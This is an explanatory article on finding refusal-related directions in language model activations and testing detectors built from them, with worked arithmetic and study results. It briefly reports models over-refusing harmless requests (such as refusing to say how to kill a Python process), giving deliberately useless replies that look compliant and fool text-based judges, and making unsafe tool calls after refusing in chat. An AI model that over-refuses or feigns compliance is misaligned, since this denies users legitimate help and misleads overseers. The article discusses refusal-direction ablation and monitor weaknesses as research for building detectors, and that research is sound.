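# Finding refusal-related representations inside language models and testing detectors built on them

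## What is a refusal-related representation, and what could a detector for it detect?

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to hold a conversation and to decline certain requests. If a user asks for a defamatory article about a politician, for example, the model will usually apologise and offer something else. As the model works towards a reply, it computes many intermediate numbers. A refusal-related representation is a pattern in these numbers that differs between requests the model goes on to refuse and requests it goes on to answer. Researchers look for these patterns mostly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they can record every intermediate number. They can turn a pattern into a detector, a small program that reads the numbers and outputs a yes or a no.

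### From tokens to directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces text one token at a time. For each token, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation, and updates it in a series of steps called layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. Recording one token's activation at the input and after each layer therefore yields 29 vectors.

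Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Information flows only forwards through the text, so a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

Researchers look for refusal-related representations in the model's activations over the last few tokens of the prompt. Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn and a few fixed tokens after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The tokens after the request are called end-of-prompt tokens, and they are identical for every request. If the activation over the final one differs between two prompts, the difference must have come from the text before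 it. The model also computes the first word of its reply from that activation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the model's "decision state", a useful label that doesn't prove the decision happens there.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives one number. For example, if activations had two entries instead of 2,048, projecting the activation (5, 10) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) would give 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The activation (10, −5) has the same length but would give 2. If activations before refusals tend to give high numbers and activations before answers tend to give low ones, the direction is a refusal direction. Researchers usually find one by subtracting one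 group's average activation from another's.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations. The most common kind, logistic regression, learns one weight for each number in the activation and converts the weighted sum into a probability. These weights also form a vector, so every such probe defines a direction. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of over-refusal triggered by emotional wording, rescales a probe's weights to length 1 and uses the result as its refusal direction.

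Directions and probes only give scores. A detector adds a threshold. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule that outputs 1 if the probe's score exceeds a set value and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 8, the activation (5, 10) above sets the detector off and (10, −5) does not. The distinction between a score and a detector matters because a score can rank current prompts almost perfectly without providing a threshold that works on future ones.

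Probing predates chat models, but the search for refusal in particular began in 2023. In October of that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* (2023) and divided it into reading (locating a concept in the activations) and control (changing the activations to change behaviour). The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps this division. Zou, Phan and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to extract a harmfulness direction in the chat model Vicuna-13B, and this direction correctly classified over 90% of held-out instructions. Also in 2023, Nina Panickssery proposed extracting a direction for refusal itself, and Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso ran first experiments on Llama 2. This work led to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues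 studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each one a single direction that changed whether the model refused when they added or removed it.

### Refusing, answering and over-refusing

Whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it are separate facts, so there are four combinations.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Intended refusal: the user wants an article falsely claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin, and the model declines. | Unwanted compliance: the user wants a batch of fake five-star reviews, and the model writes them. |
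| Harmless request | Over-refusal: the user asks how to kill a Python process, and the model replies that it cannot assist with illegal activities. | Intended compliance: the user asks for three health benefits of yoga, and the model lists them. |

The heroin and yoga requests come from Arditi and colleagues, and the fake reviews are only an illustration. The Python refusal comes from *Think Before Refusal* (2025), where a fine-tuned Llama 2 model gave that reply to a programmer's everyday question about stopping a program. Joad and colleagues sort their test prompts into the same four pools. From these they calculate a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and an over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

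Both rates depend on what counts as refusing. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and graded the replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, a model might decline to promote harmful activities and then suggest ways to kill time at an airport. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades, splitting the mixed replies into partial refusals and partial compliance, and then merges the four into two classes. Any yes-or-no detector of refusal depends on a similar decision about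 how to classify mixed replies.

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues include requests that lack information or exceed the model's abilities. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, came across similar cases by accident. Their collection of ordinary chats contained instructions such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence attached, and the models' first-token probabilities for these looked much like those for refusals. Kazei's refusals are admissions that the model does not know a fact. Nobody would call it over-refusal when a model declines to translate a missing sentence, but the reply is still a refusal of sorts, and whoever builds a refusal detector has to say whether it should fire there.

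### Three possible targets

A refusal-related detector might flag that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or that a finished reply is a refusal. People use the word "safety" for all three, but the labels for each come from different sources.

Harmfulness is a property of the request, so a person can label it without running a model, and the same label applies for every model. The production probes of Kramár and colleagues, for example, are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, whether or not Gemini would have refused them. A coming refusal depends on both the model and the prompt. To label it, a researcher has to generate the model's reply and grade it, then repeat the process for each new model, because one model may answer a request that another refuses. A researcher can recognise a refusal in a finished reply by reading the text, without using activations.

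In the four-cell table, a harmfulness detector and a detector of coming refusals should give identical outputs on intended refusals and intended compliance, so testing only on those two cells cannot show which detector has been built. The other two cells distinguish them. On the Python question, a refusal detector should fire and a harmfulness detector should not, and the reverse should hold on the fake reviews. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected prompts of all four kinds for this reason in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and found signs that the models also represent the two properties separately.

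A capable language model can usually tell whether a finished reply is a refusal. The lists of stock phrases ("I'm sorry", "As an AI") that many activation studies use to label their data are much less reliable. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on replies to XSTest-style questions using F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A keyword list scored 71.0 and GPT-4 scored 98.1. Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both counted refusals by matching phrases. Rao and colleagues also point out that whether a reply is harmless doesn't show whether it is a refusal. After the Python question, the correct instructions and the needless apology are equally harmless. Their human annotators agreed more on whether a reply was a refusal (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on whether a request was harmful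 (0.55). So labels for a refusal detector can be good if the researcher grades replies carefully, while labels for a harmfulness detector are less reliable to begin with.

### Why read activations when the reply is there to read?

One reason is time. The activation over the last end-of-prompt token exists before the first word of the reply does. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei could use it to separate questions the model would decline for lack of knowledge from questions it would answer wrongly, with an AUROC of 0.944. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.)

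The head start is longer in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave these models harmful prompts and trained a probe to predict whether the final reply would be safe, which in their setting meant a refusal. From activations after 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict replies that the model produced up to 50 sentences later. A monitor could also read the reasoning up to that point, so the probe should be compared with monitors that do. On complete reasoning chains for one benchmark, StrongReject, the probe had an F1 of 69, and the best text-based monitor in the comparison, GPT-4.1-nano, had 52. Language models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so a current one might close some of that gap.

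Another reason is that probes add little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report better performance than some language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their findings shaped probes that Google DeepMind has deployed on Gemini. Refusals can also be detected without a model's activations. Kainan and Zychlinski ran the model for a single generation step and used only the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens. A nearest-neighbour classifier on those probabilities identified refusals with an F1 of about 0.99 or higher (out of 1) in all seven models they tried, including GPT-4o, for which they could see only the 20 likeliest tokens. The test was easy, because the refusal class consisted of chats built from a standard set of harmful prompts and was labelled by that origin. Even so, a refusal detector that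 needs access to a model's internals should outperform this baseline to justify that access.

The most interesting reason is that what a model's internal activations indicate can differ from what its text says. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched requests, once in plain chat and once with tools, such as a function that changes a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. A monitor that scans replies for apologies would miss these calls, because a tool call contains no reply to scan. The score along the refusal direction tended to be lower before unsafe calls, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. This makes it useful but well short of dependable, since an AUROC of 0.76 means that the score puts about one in four pairs of unsafe and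 safe cases in the wrong order.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) measured a refusal probe's score at each token of several models' reasoning. In the poorly aligned models, the score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply, and the model complied. They interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may have tracked harmfulness instead, because all the refusals in its training data came from harmful prompts and the normal replies came from an ordinary chat dataset. By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes replies that look compliant but are deliberately useless. These replies fooled every text-based judge tested, but probes could detect them.

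### Finding a representation and having a detector

Researchers in this area commonly make two claims, often in the same sentence. The first is that they have found a representation of refusal, meaning something in the model's activations that varies with whether it refuses. A stronger version adds that the model uses this representation when it refuses. The second claim is that a detector built on the representation is reliable. This means that, with its threshold fixed in advance, the detector catches most refusals and flags little else, on prompts unlike those used to build it.

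Evidence for the first claim can be surprisingly easy to get. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some flat boundary will separate almost any two groups of a few hundred prompts, even groups chosen at random. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out prompts, and Kazei compresses the 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting a probe. But held-out prompts from the same dataset still share its topics and phrasing, and a probe may succeed by detecting those. Causal experiments, in which researchers change the activations and observe the behaviour, give stronger evidence that the model uses a direction, but they don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues, who ran such experiments, say that their "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger", and a direction for danger would make a poor detector of over-refusal.

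Accurate detection also doesn't show that the model uses the information the detector relies on. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of extracting a direction that represents how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote.

A detector can fail even when the information it needs is present. In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones, partly because the probes averaged their scores across tokens. A short harmful passage has little effect on the average over a long document. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead did better on long prompts, even though they were also trained only on short ones.

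## How is a refusal direction computed from a model's activations?

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction using difference in means, which subtracts the average activation for one group of prompts from the average for another. The arithmetic takes a few lines of code, but choosing the prompts and deciding which of them the model has refused are harder.

### Difference in means, step by step

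The researcher starts with a contrast set, two groups of prompts that differ in the property of interest. For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions, and another 32 of each to choose between them. They drew the harmful instructions from four collections of requests that a safe model should decline (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They removed instructions that overlapped with their later test data.

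The next step is to put each prompt into the chat template, run the model over it once, and record the activation at one layer and one token, usually an end-of-prompt token. The researcher then averages the activations within each group, subtracts, and divides the result by its own length:

d = (average activation for refused prompts) − (average activation for answered prompts)

u = d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, and u is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate direction for each combination of layer and end-of-prompt token.

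Suppose activations had only two entries. Two refused prompts have the activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average to (3, 1). Two answered prompts have (0, 1) and (2, −1), which average to (1, 0). The difference between the averages is (2, 1), and its length is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.236. Dividing the difference by its length gives the unit vector (0.894, 0.447). As a check, the two averages project onto this direction at 3.130 and 0.894, which are 2.236 apart, the same as the length of the difference.

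Normalising discards the length of the difference vector, which is the distance between the two averages. That distance is hard to compare across models anyway, because their activations have very different scales. Kazei measured the activations leaving the last layer and found an average length of about 1,640 in Qwen3-1.7B and 39 in Llama 3.2 3B. A gap of 20 between two groups would be about 1% of the average length in the first model and about half of it in the second.

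### What averaging removes and what it leaves in

A prompt's activation reflects its topic, length, language and tone as well as anything related to refusal. Averaging the activations in each group removes random variation between prompts. Subtracting one average from the other then removes what the groups have in common, so length cancels out if both contain the same mix of long and short prompts. But anything more common in one group stays in the difference, whether or not it is related to refusal.

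The random part averages out with few prompts. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of 0. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts per group. To check that this was enough, they built a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones, then recomputed the direction from each of 100 samples of 32 prompts per group. The cosine similarity between these directions and the reference averaged 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90.

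They also repeated a steering experiment with up to 128 prompts per group. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Refusal rates changed by at most 4 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the resampling, because the steering was so strong that the model refused nearly everything in both versions, so any difference would be hard to see.

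A larger sample doesn't remove the effect of content that a whole group of prompts shares. When Joad and colleagues built a second reference direction from XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, directions from the large pool had an average cosine of only 0.70 with it. That is far above chance but still an angle of about 46 degrees. So 32 prompts can be enough to estimate the direction for a given contrast set, but another contrast set may give a noticeably different one.

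The most obvious thing a group of prompts can share is a topic. HarmBench's requests are about weapons, fraud and hacking, while Alpaca's are about things like yoga, so the difference between their average activations will reflect crime as well as refusal. One remedy is to match the prompts. "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "How do I get back into my own email account?" share a topic and most of their words, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's largely removes the part related to email. XSTest comes close to this kind of matching because its 200 unsafe prompts are slightly altered versions of its safe ones.

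Matching prompts is laborious, and many contrast sets are built without it. Joad and colleagues built one for each of eleven kinds of refusal. For nine of these sets, the prompts to be refused came from the datasets CoCoNot or SorryBench. Neither supplied matching harmless prompts, so the harmless prompts came from WildGuardMix. Sharing one harmless pool makes the directions easier to compare with each other, but any difference in style between CoCoNot and WildGuardMix can end up in the direction. There is some evidence that such differences didn't dominate, because the direction from CoCoNot's safety prompts was closer to the safety directions from other datasets than to the other CoCoNot directions.

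### Other ways to find a representation

The main alternatives use the same recorded activations, but they need different things and they tend to pick up different kinds of unwanted content.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Unwanted content it may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Two labelled groups, a few dozen prompts each | Anything that differs on average between the groups, especially topic |
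| Logistic-regression probe | Two labelled groups, preferably larger, and held-out prompts to detect overfitting | Any cue that happens to separate the groups, however incidental |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | An autoencoder trained for that model and layer, and labelled groups to rank its features | Features for topics that are common among refused prompts |
| Individual neurons | The model itself, and a contrast set to choose the neurons | Whatever else the chosen neurons respond to |

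Unlike a difference in means, a trained probe takes into account how much the activations vary within each group. In the two-number example, suppose the first number has a variance of 4 within each group and the second has a variance of 0.25. The difference in means is (2, 1), so it relies mostly on the first number. But the groups overlap heavily on that number and much less on the second, so a good classifier should rely mostly on the second. If both groups are bell-shaped with these variances, and the two numbers vary independently within a group, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4). Normalised, these weights are about (0.124, 0.992), a direction about 56 degrees away from the difference in means.

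Kazei found a similar gap in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the probe that separated refusals from wrong answers was 63 degrees away from the difference in means at the same layer. To see what each direction stood for, Kazei passed it through the model's output layer, which scores every token. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the probe were all versions of "as", and the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The top token for the difference in means was also "as", but its high-scoring tokens included "current", "currently" and "present". Kazei concludes that the difference in means includes content about the topic that the probe mostly leaves out. This is plausible, since the model refused only questions about events after its training data ended. However, those refusals are also about lacking current information, so some of these words may come from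 the refusal rather than the topic.

The probe's direction isn't obviously better, either. A direction that mostly represents the opening word "As" could miss refusals that begin differently. A probe can also use any cue that works on its training prompts, including a quirk of punctuation in one dataset.

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look inside a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and ideally each corresponds to one recognisable concept. Joad and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it fires (is active at all) on refused prompts:

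score = (share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires)

They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features to get a refusal direction. They chose ten after trying every number from 1 to 15, because fewer features gave unstable results and more added noise. When they instead weighted the top features by how strongly each activated, the result was close to the difference in means, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. The two methods therefore recover much of the same direction, and the autoencoder breaks it into parts that a person can inspect.

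This kind of score ranks features higher if they rarely fire outside refusals. In Kazei's data, a feature linked to hedging fired on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers, so it would score 0.70. The feature for the opening word "As" fired on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers, so it would score 0.51. The "As" feature is the one most directly tied to how the refusals begin, but a researcher who used only this ranking might overlook it.

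Naming the features is less reliable than ranking them. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 name each feature from the prompts that activated it most. It named the same feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, so at least one name mostly describes the prompts rather than the feature. Topic can therefore affect this method too, through the ranking or the names.

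The method also requires a suitable trained autoencoder. Joad and colleagues could find none for Qwen-7B-Chat, so they left that model out of this part of their work. Kazei used one trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. It captured only about half of the variance in the chat version's activations, so it could have missed a refusal feature.

Individual neurons avoid this problem because they come with the model, so nobody has to train an autoencoder or supply labels to get them. A neuron is one unit of the small network inside each layer, and a model has many thousands of them. Researchers need labels only to find out which neurons are related to refusal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that accounting for a behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, although the usual objection to using neurons is that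 a single one responds to several unrelated things. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* builds on related work and picks out neurons by comparing contrasting prompts. In some cases, eight pairs of prompts were enough to find the neurons behind a behaviour.

With so few pairs, it would be easy to choose neurons that respond to the topic of those prompts. More generally, for any method that scores neurons and keeps the best ones, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that researchers rarely test directly whether the high-scoring neurons are the ones that matter causally.

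The difference in means is a good first method because it needs few prompts and has no settings to tune. It also makes sense to train a probe on the same activations. If the two directions differ a lot, the researcher should find out what each one represents before calling either one "refusal".

### Which prompts count as refused?

All of these methods need labels, which can come from the dataset or from the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues labelled their prompts by source, putting everything from the four harmful collections in one group and everything from Alpaca in the other. These labels approximate refusal reasonably well when a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, as theirs did, but less well as the model answers more of them.

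Dataset labels can also be wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, had three experts judge 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a large benchmark for over-refusal. Half came from its set of difficult but supposedly harmless prompts and half from its toxic set. Of the prompts the experts considered harmful, 28% were labelled harmless. These made up more than a third of the supposedly harmless half. One prompt in the supposedly harmless set asks how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. A researcher who used these prompts as the harmless group would subtract the activations for some harmful requests from those for others, and would count some justified refusals as over-refusals.

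Kazei instead labelled prompts by the model's behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. With this method, the size of the refused group depends on how often the model refuses. This is a practical problem for studying over-refusal, because a model that rarely over-refuses may produce only a handful of examples.

Joad and colleagues combined the two kinds of label. They put a prompt in the refused group only if its dataset marked it as one to decline and the model declined it, and in the other group only if it was harmless and the model answered it. This removes many labelling errors. But in the safety datasets, it leaves only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, so these groups cannot be used to separate refusal from harmfulness.

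The direction depends heavily on which prompts go into each group. Joad and colleagues used only harmless prompts and subtracted the average activation for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. The result was nearly perpendicular to their usual direction, with a cosine of about 0.10. It was also less reproducible, with repeated estimates having an average cosine of 0.77 with each other, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction. The repeated estimates still agreed too closely for noise alone to explain the cosine of 0.10. Any report of a "refusal direction" should therefore state which prompts went into each group.

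### Recognising a refusal in a reply

The quickest way to label replies is to search them for stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did. They acknowledge that this does not measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so they also used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to check for harmful content.

Phrase matching fails when a model apologises and then answers. In Kazei's experiment, Llama 3.2 3B failed to correctly answer 487 questions about recent events. It refused 475 of them and began the other 12 replies like refusals ("I'm not aware of...") before giving a wrong answer. A phrase list would probably have labelled all 12 as refusals. Kazei used a language model to grade the replies after finding an earlier phrase-based grader too brittle.

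Small classifiers can now identify refusals well. *DDOR* finds the words that cause an over-refusal by repeatedly deleting parts of a refused prompt and checking whether the model still refuses what is left. For the question about killing a Python process, the word that remains is "kill". This method needs many judgements per prompt, so Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, to make them. To check the classifier, they had three experts label 200 replies it had labelled as refusals and 200 it had not. The experts didn't see the classifier's labels, and a majority vote decided the expert label for each reply.

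| | Experts: refusal | Experts: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: refusal | 194 | 6 |
| Classifier: not a refusal | 0 | 200 |

So 97% of its flags were correct, and it missed none of the refusals in the sample. Its F1 is 0.985 and its kappa is 0.97.

These figures are excellent, but true recall (the share of refusals that the classifier flags) could be below the measured 100%. Zhou and colleagues sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, however rare flagged replies are in practice. A common rule of thumb says that if n checks turn up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 3/200, or 1.5% of the replies the classifier lets through. Suppose it processes 10,000 replies and flags 1,000. It would find about 970 real refusals but could miss up to 135 among the other 9,000, which would lower recall to 88%. The sampled replies also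 answered shortened prompts, some of them sentence fragments, so the classifier might do better or worse on ordinary conversations.

A researcher who used the same classifier to label both prompts and replies would get accurate refusal labels but poor harmfulness labels. On the 300 OR-Bench prompts, it labeled 75% of the harmless ones unsafe. Many of those prompts were written to look harmful, so it would presumably do better on ordinary requests.

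Human labels remain the standard for checking other labels, but few researchers can afford them for thousands of replies. Kazei had other language models check the grader instead. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the grader on all 30 replies in a sample, though by the same rule of thumb the two could still disagree on up to 10% of replies overall. A search-assisted Gemini system regraded all 784 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.78, so most but not all of the labels would stay the same with a different grader.

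Random labelling errors do little harm to the direction itself. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in the refused group of the two-number example were really answered. The group's average moves from (3, 1) to 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0), which is (2.8, 0.9). Subtracting the answered group's average, (1, 0), leaves (1.8, 0.9), which is shorter than (2, 1) but points in the same direction. Systematic errors do more harm. If the wrongly labelled prompts are all medical questions, for which the model says "As an AI, I can't replace a doctor" and then answers, the refused group's average will shift towards medicine, and so will the direction. Even random errors do harm when a researcher tests a detector, because some of its correct outputs will count as mistakes.

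### Checking the code

Several programming mistakes produce a plausible but wrong direction without an error message. Researchers usually process prompts in batches, and the software adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts so that all have the same length. If the padding goes at the end, the last position holds a padding token for every prompt except the longest, and code that reads the last position records the wrong activation. To catch this, the researcher can compute the direction from a few dozen prompts run one at a time and compare it with the direction from the same prompts run in batches. The cosine similarity should be close to 1, with small differences because batching slightly changes the rounding. Printing the token at the position being read also helps, since chat templates differ between models.

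The widely used Hugging Face library also makes it easy to mix up two versions of the last layer's activations. When it returns a model's activations layer by layer, the last entry has already gone through the model's final normalisation step, but the others have not. Kazei trained the same kind of probe on the last layer's activations with and without this normalisation. Accuracy was almost identical (89.4% and 88.9%, respectively), but the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.49. A researcher who computed a direction on one version and applied it to the other therefore couldn't detect the mistake from the probe's high accuracy. An earlier check of the sparse autoencoder had a similar error. It used activations from the wrong layer and suggested that the autoencoder captured 82% of the variance, but the figure at the right layer was 50%.

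Researchers often rescale each entry of the activations to the same spread before training a probe, so the probe's weights apply to the rescaled entries. To get a direction in the original space, they have to undo any compression, divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation, and normalise the result. Without this conversion, the probe's direction can't be meaningfully compared with the difference in means.

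A final check is to shuffle the labels and recompute the difference in means several times. Two random groups of 32 prompts always differ a little, and normalising gives even a meaningless difference a length of 1, so the lengths have to be compared before normalising. If the real difference is not clearly longer than the shuffled ones, the contrast set hasn't produced a direction worth testing.

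## At which layers and tokens does the refusal signal appear?

A difference in means uses activations from one layer and one token position. Nobody knows in advance which will work best, so researchers compute a direction for every combination and compare the results. If a model has 32 layers and its chat template puts 5 tokens after the request, there are 32 × 5 = 160 candidates. Computing them takes little compute because one run over each prompt yields the activations at all 160 places. Choosing between them is harder, and the highest score among the 160 usually slightly overstates how well that direction works.

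Researchers count token positions backwards, so −1 is the last token before the reply. In a template with five end-of-prompt tokens, −5 is the marker that closes the user's turn. Some papers number layers differently from others. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so "layer 14" in a paper that records outputs is "layer 15" in a paper that records inputs, as Siu, Crispino and colleagues point out in *COSMIC* (2025).

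### Why the middle layers usually win

Joad and colleagues chose layers and token positions using held-out prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, they used layer 20 at position −2. For Qwen-7B, which has 32 layers, they used layer 14 at position −1. For Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers, they used layer 16 at position −2 for steering and layer 12 at position −5 for ablation. All of these layers are between 38% and 50% of the way through the model. The two choices for Llama show that the best layer depends on whether the direction is used for steering or ablation.

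Early layers do badly because the model has done little processing of the request at that point. When a template token enters the first layer, its activation depends only on the token itself, so it is the same for every prompt and the difference in means is zero. Attention then has to bring in information from the request, and the model has to combine the words. For example, neither "kill" nor "process" alone is enough to tell whether a request is about software.

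Late layers pose a different problem because their activations increasingly reflect the next word. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last 20% of layers because a direction found there might represent only the "I" or "As" that opens a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports this concern. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating a direction for refusals of harmful requests did almost nothing at layer 9 but had an effect at layers 20 and 31. At layer 31, the ablation also affected a second category of refusals. The remaining refusals changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. The confidence intervals are wide, but the pattern suggests that late layers carry much of a refusal's wording.

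Researchers also find the best results in middle layers partly because they search there. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tests only every second layer between the 25th and 80th percentiles of depth, because earlier work found steering more effective in the middle. It would therefore miss a good direction at layer 5 of a 32-layer model.

### Three ways to choose

Separation is the criterion that takes the least compute. The researcher projects held-out prompts onto each candidate direction and keeps the layer and token position where the two groups overlap least.

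A second criterion is the effect on behaviour. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate by how far ablating it lowered refusal on their harmful validation prompts. They also required that adding it made refusal likely on harmless prompts, and that ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on those prompts. To avoid generating thousands of replies, they estimated refusal from the probability that a reply's first token was one that typically opens a refusal. For Llama 3 this token was "I", since its refusals typically begin "I cannot". The estimate is wrong when a compliant reply starts with the same token, as in "I can do that!", and each model family needs a new list of opening tokens.

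A direction that separates the groups well sometimes also steers the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a refusal direction from the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B did both, with a separation of 0.988. But on factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, small nonlinear networks could recover most answers from layer 15, while steering in the middle of the model had little or no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the model's own output layer could already turn the activations into the right answer. So information can be present at a layer in a form that steering along one direction doesn't change.

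COSMIC offers a third criterion, which ignores the model's output words. It asks whether adding a direction makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones inside the model, and whether removing it does the reverse. Siu and colleagues start from the same grid of candidates, using 180 prompts per group and the last five positions, and then proceed as follows:

1. They find the 10% of layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. These layers serve as the place to measure effects.
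2. For each candidate, they add the direction on harmless validation prompts and remove it on harmful ones, then record the measuring layers' activations over the first token of the reply.
3. They calculate two cosine similarities, one between harmless prompts with the direction added and untouched harmful prompts, and one between harmful prompts with it removed and untouched harmless prompts. The sum is the candidate's score.
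4. They discard candidates from the last 20% of layers and candidates that disturb the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, and pick the highest score among the rest.

The two-number example from the previous section shows the arithmetic. The refused prompts average (3, 1), the answered ones average (1, 0), and the candidate is their difference, (2, 1). Adding the candidate to (1, 0) gives (3, 1), so the first similarity is 1. Removing the part of (3, 1) that lies along the candidate leaves (0.2, −0.4), whose similarity to (1, 0) is 0.45. The score is 1.45 out of a possible 2. The first similarity means little here, because adding a difference in means always turns one average into the other at the layer and token where it was computed. In a real model, the effects in other layers are informative.

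Position −1 needs an extra filter because it is next to the first token of the reply, where an edit at a late layer can change the recorded activations without changing whether the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores at the other four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the score at −1 rose again after that. Siu and colleagues therefore reject directions at −1 from layers beyond the typical peak of the other positions.

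They also ran Arditi and colleagues' behavioural criterion on the same models, so the choices can be compared directly. The table gives the layer first, then the position.

| Model | Number of layers | Behavioural criterion | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 12, −5 | 11, −1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11, −5 | 10, −5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 25, −5 | 25, −5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15, −1 | 15, −1 |
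| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 50, −3 | 49, −3 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 14, −1 | 14, −4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 23, −1 | 23, −2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | none found | 0, −4 |

In the first seven models, the behavioural criterion and COSMIC selected layers at most one apart, but they selected different token positions in three of the models. Their agreement on layers depends on how the researcher edits the activations. With a variant of ablation that leaves in place the amount of the direction normally present on harmless prompts, the behavioural criterion selected layer 41 for Llama-3.1-70B and COSMIC selected layer 32.

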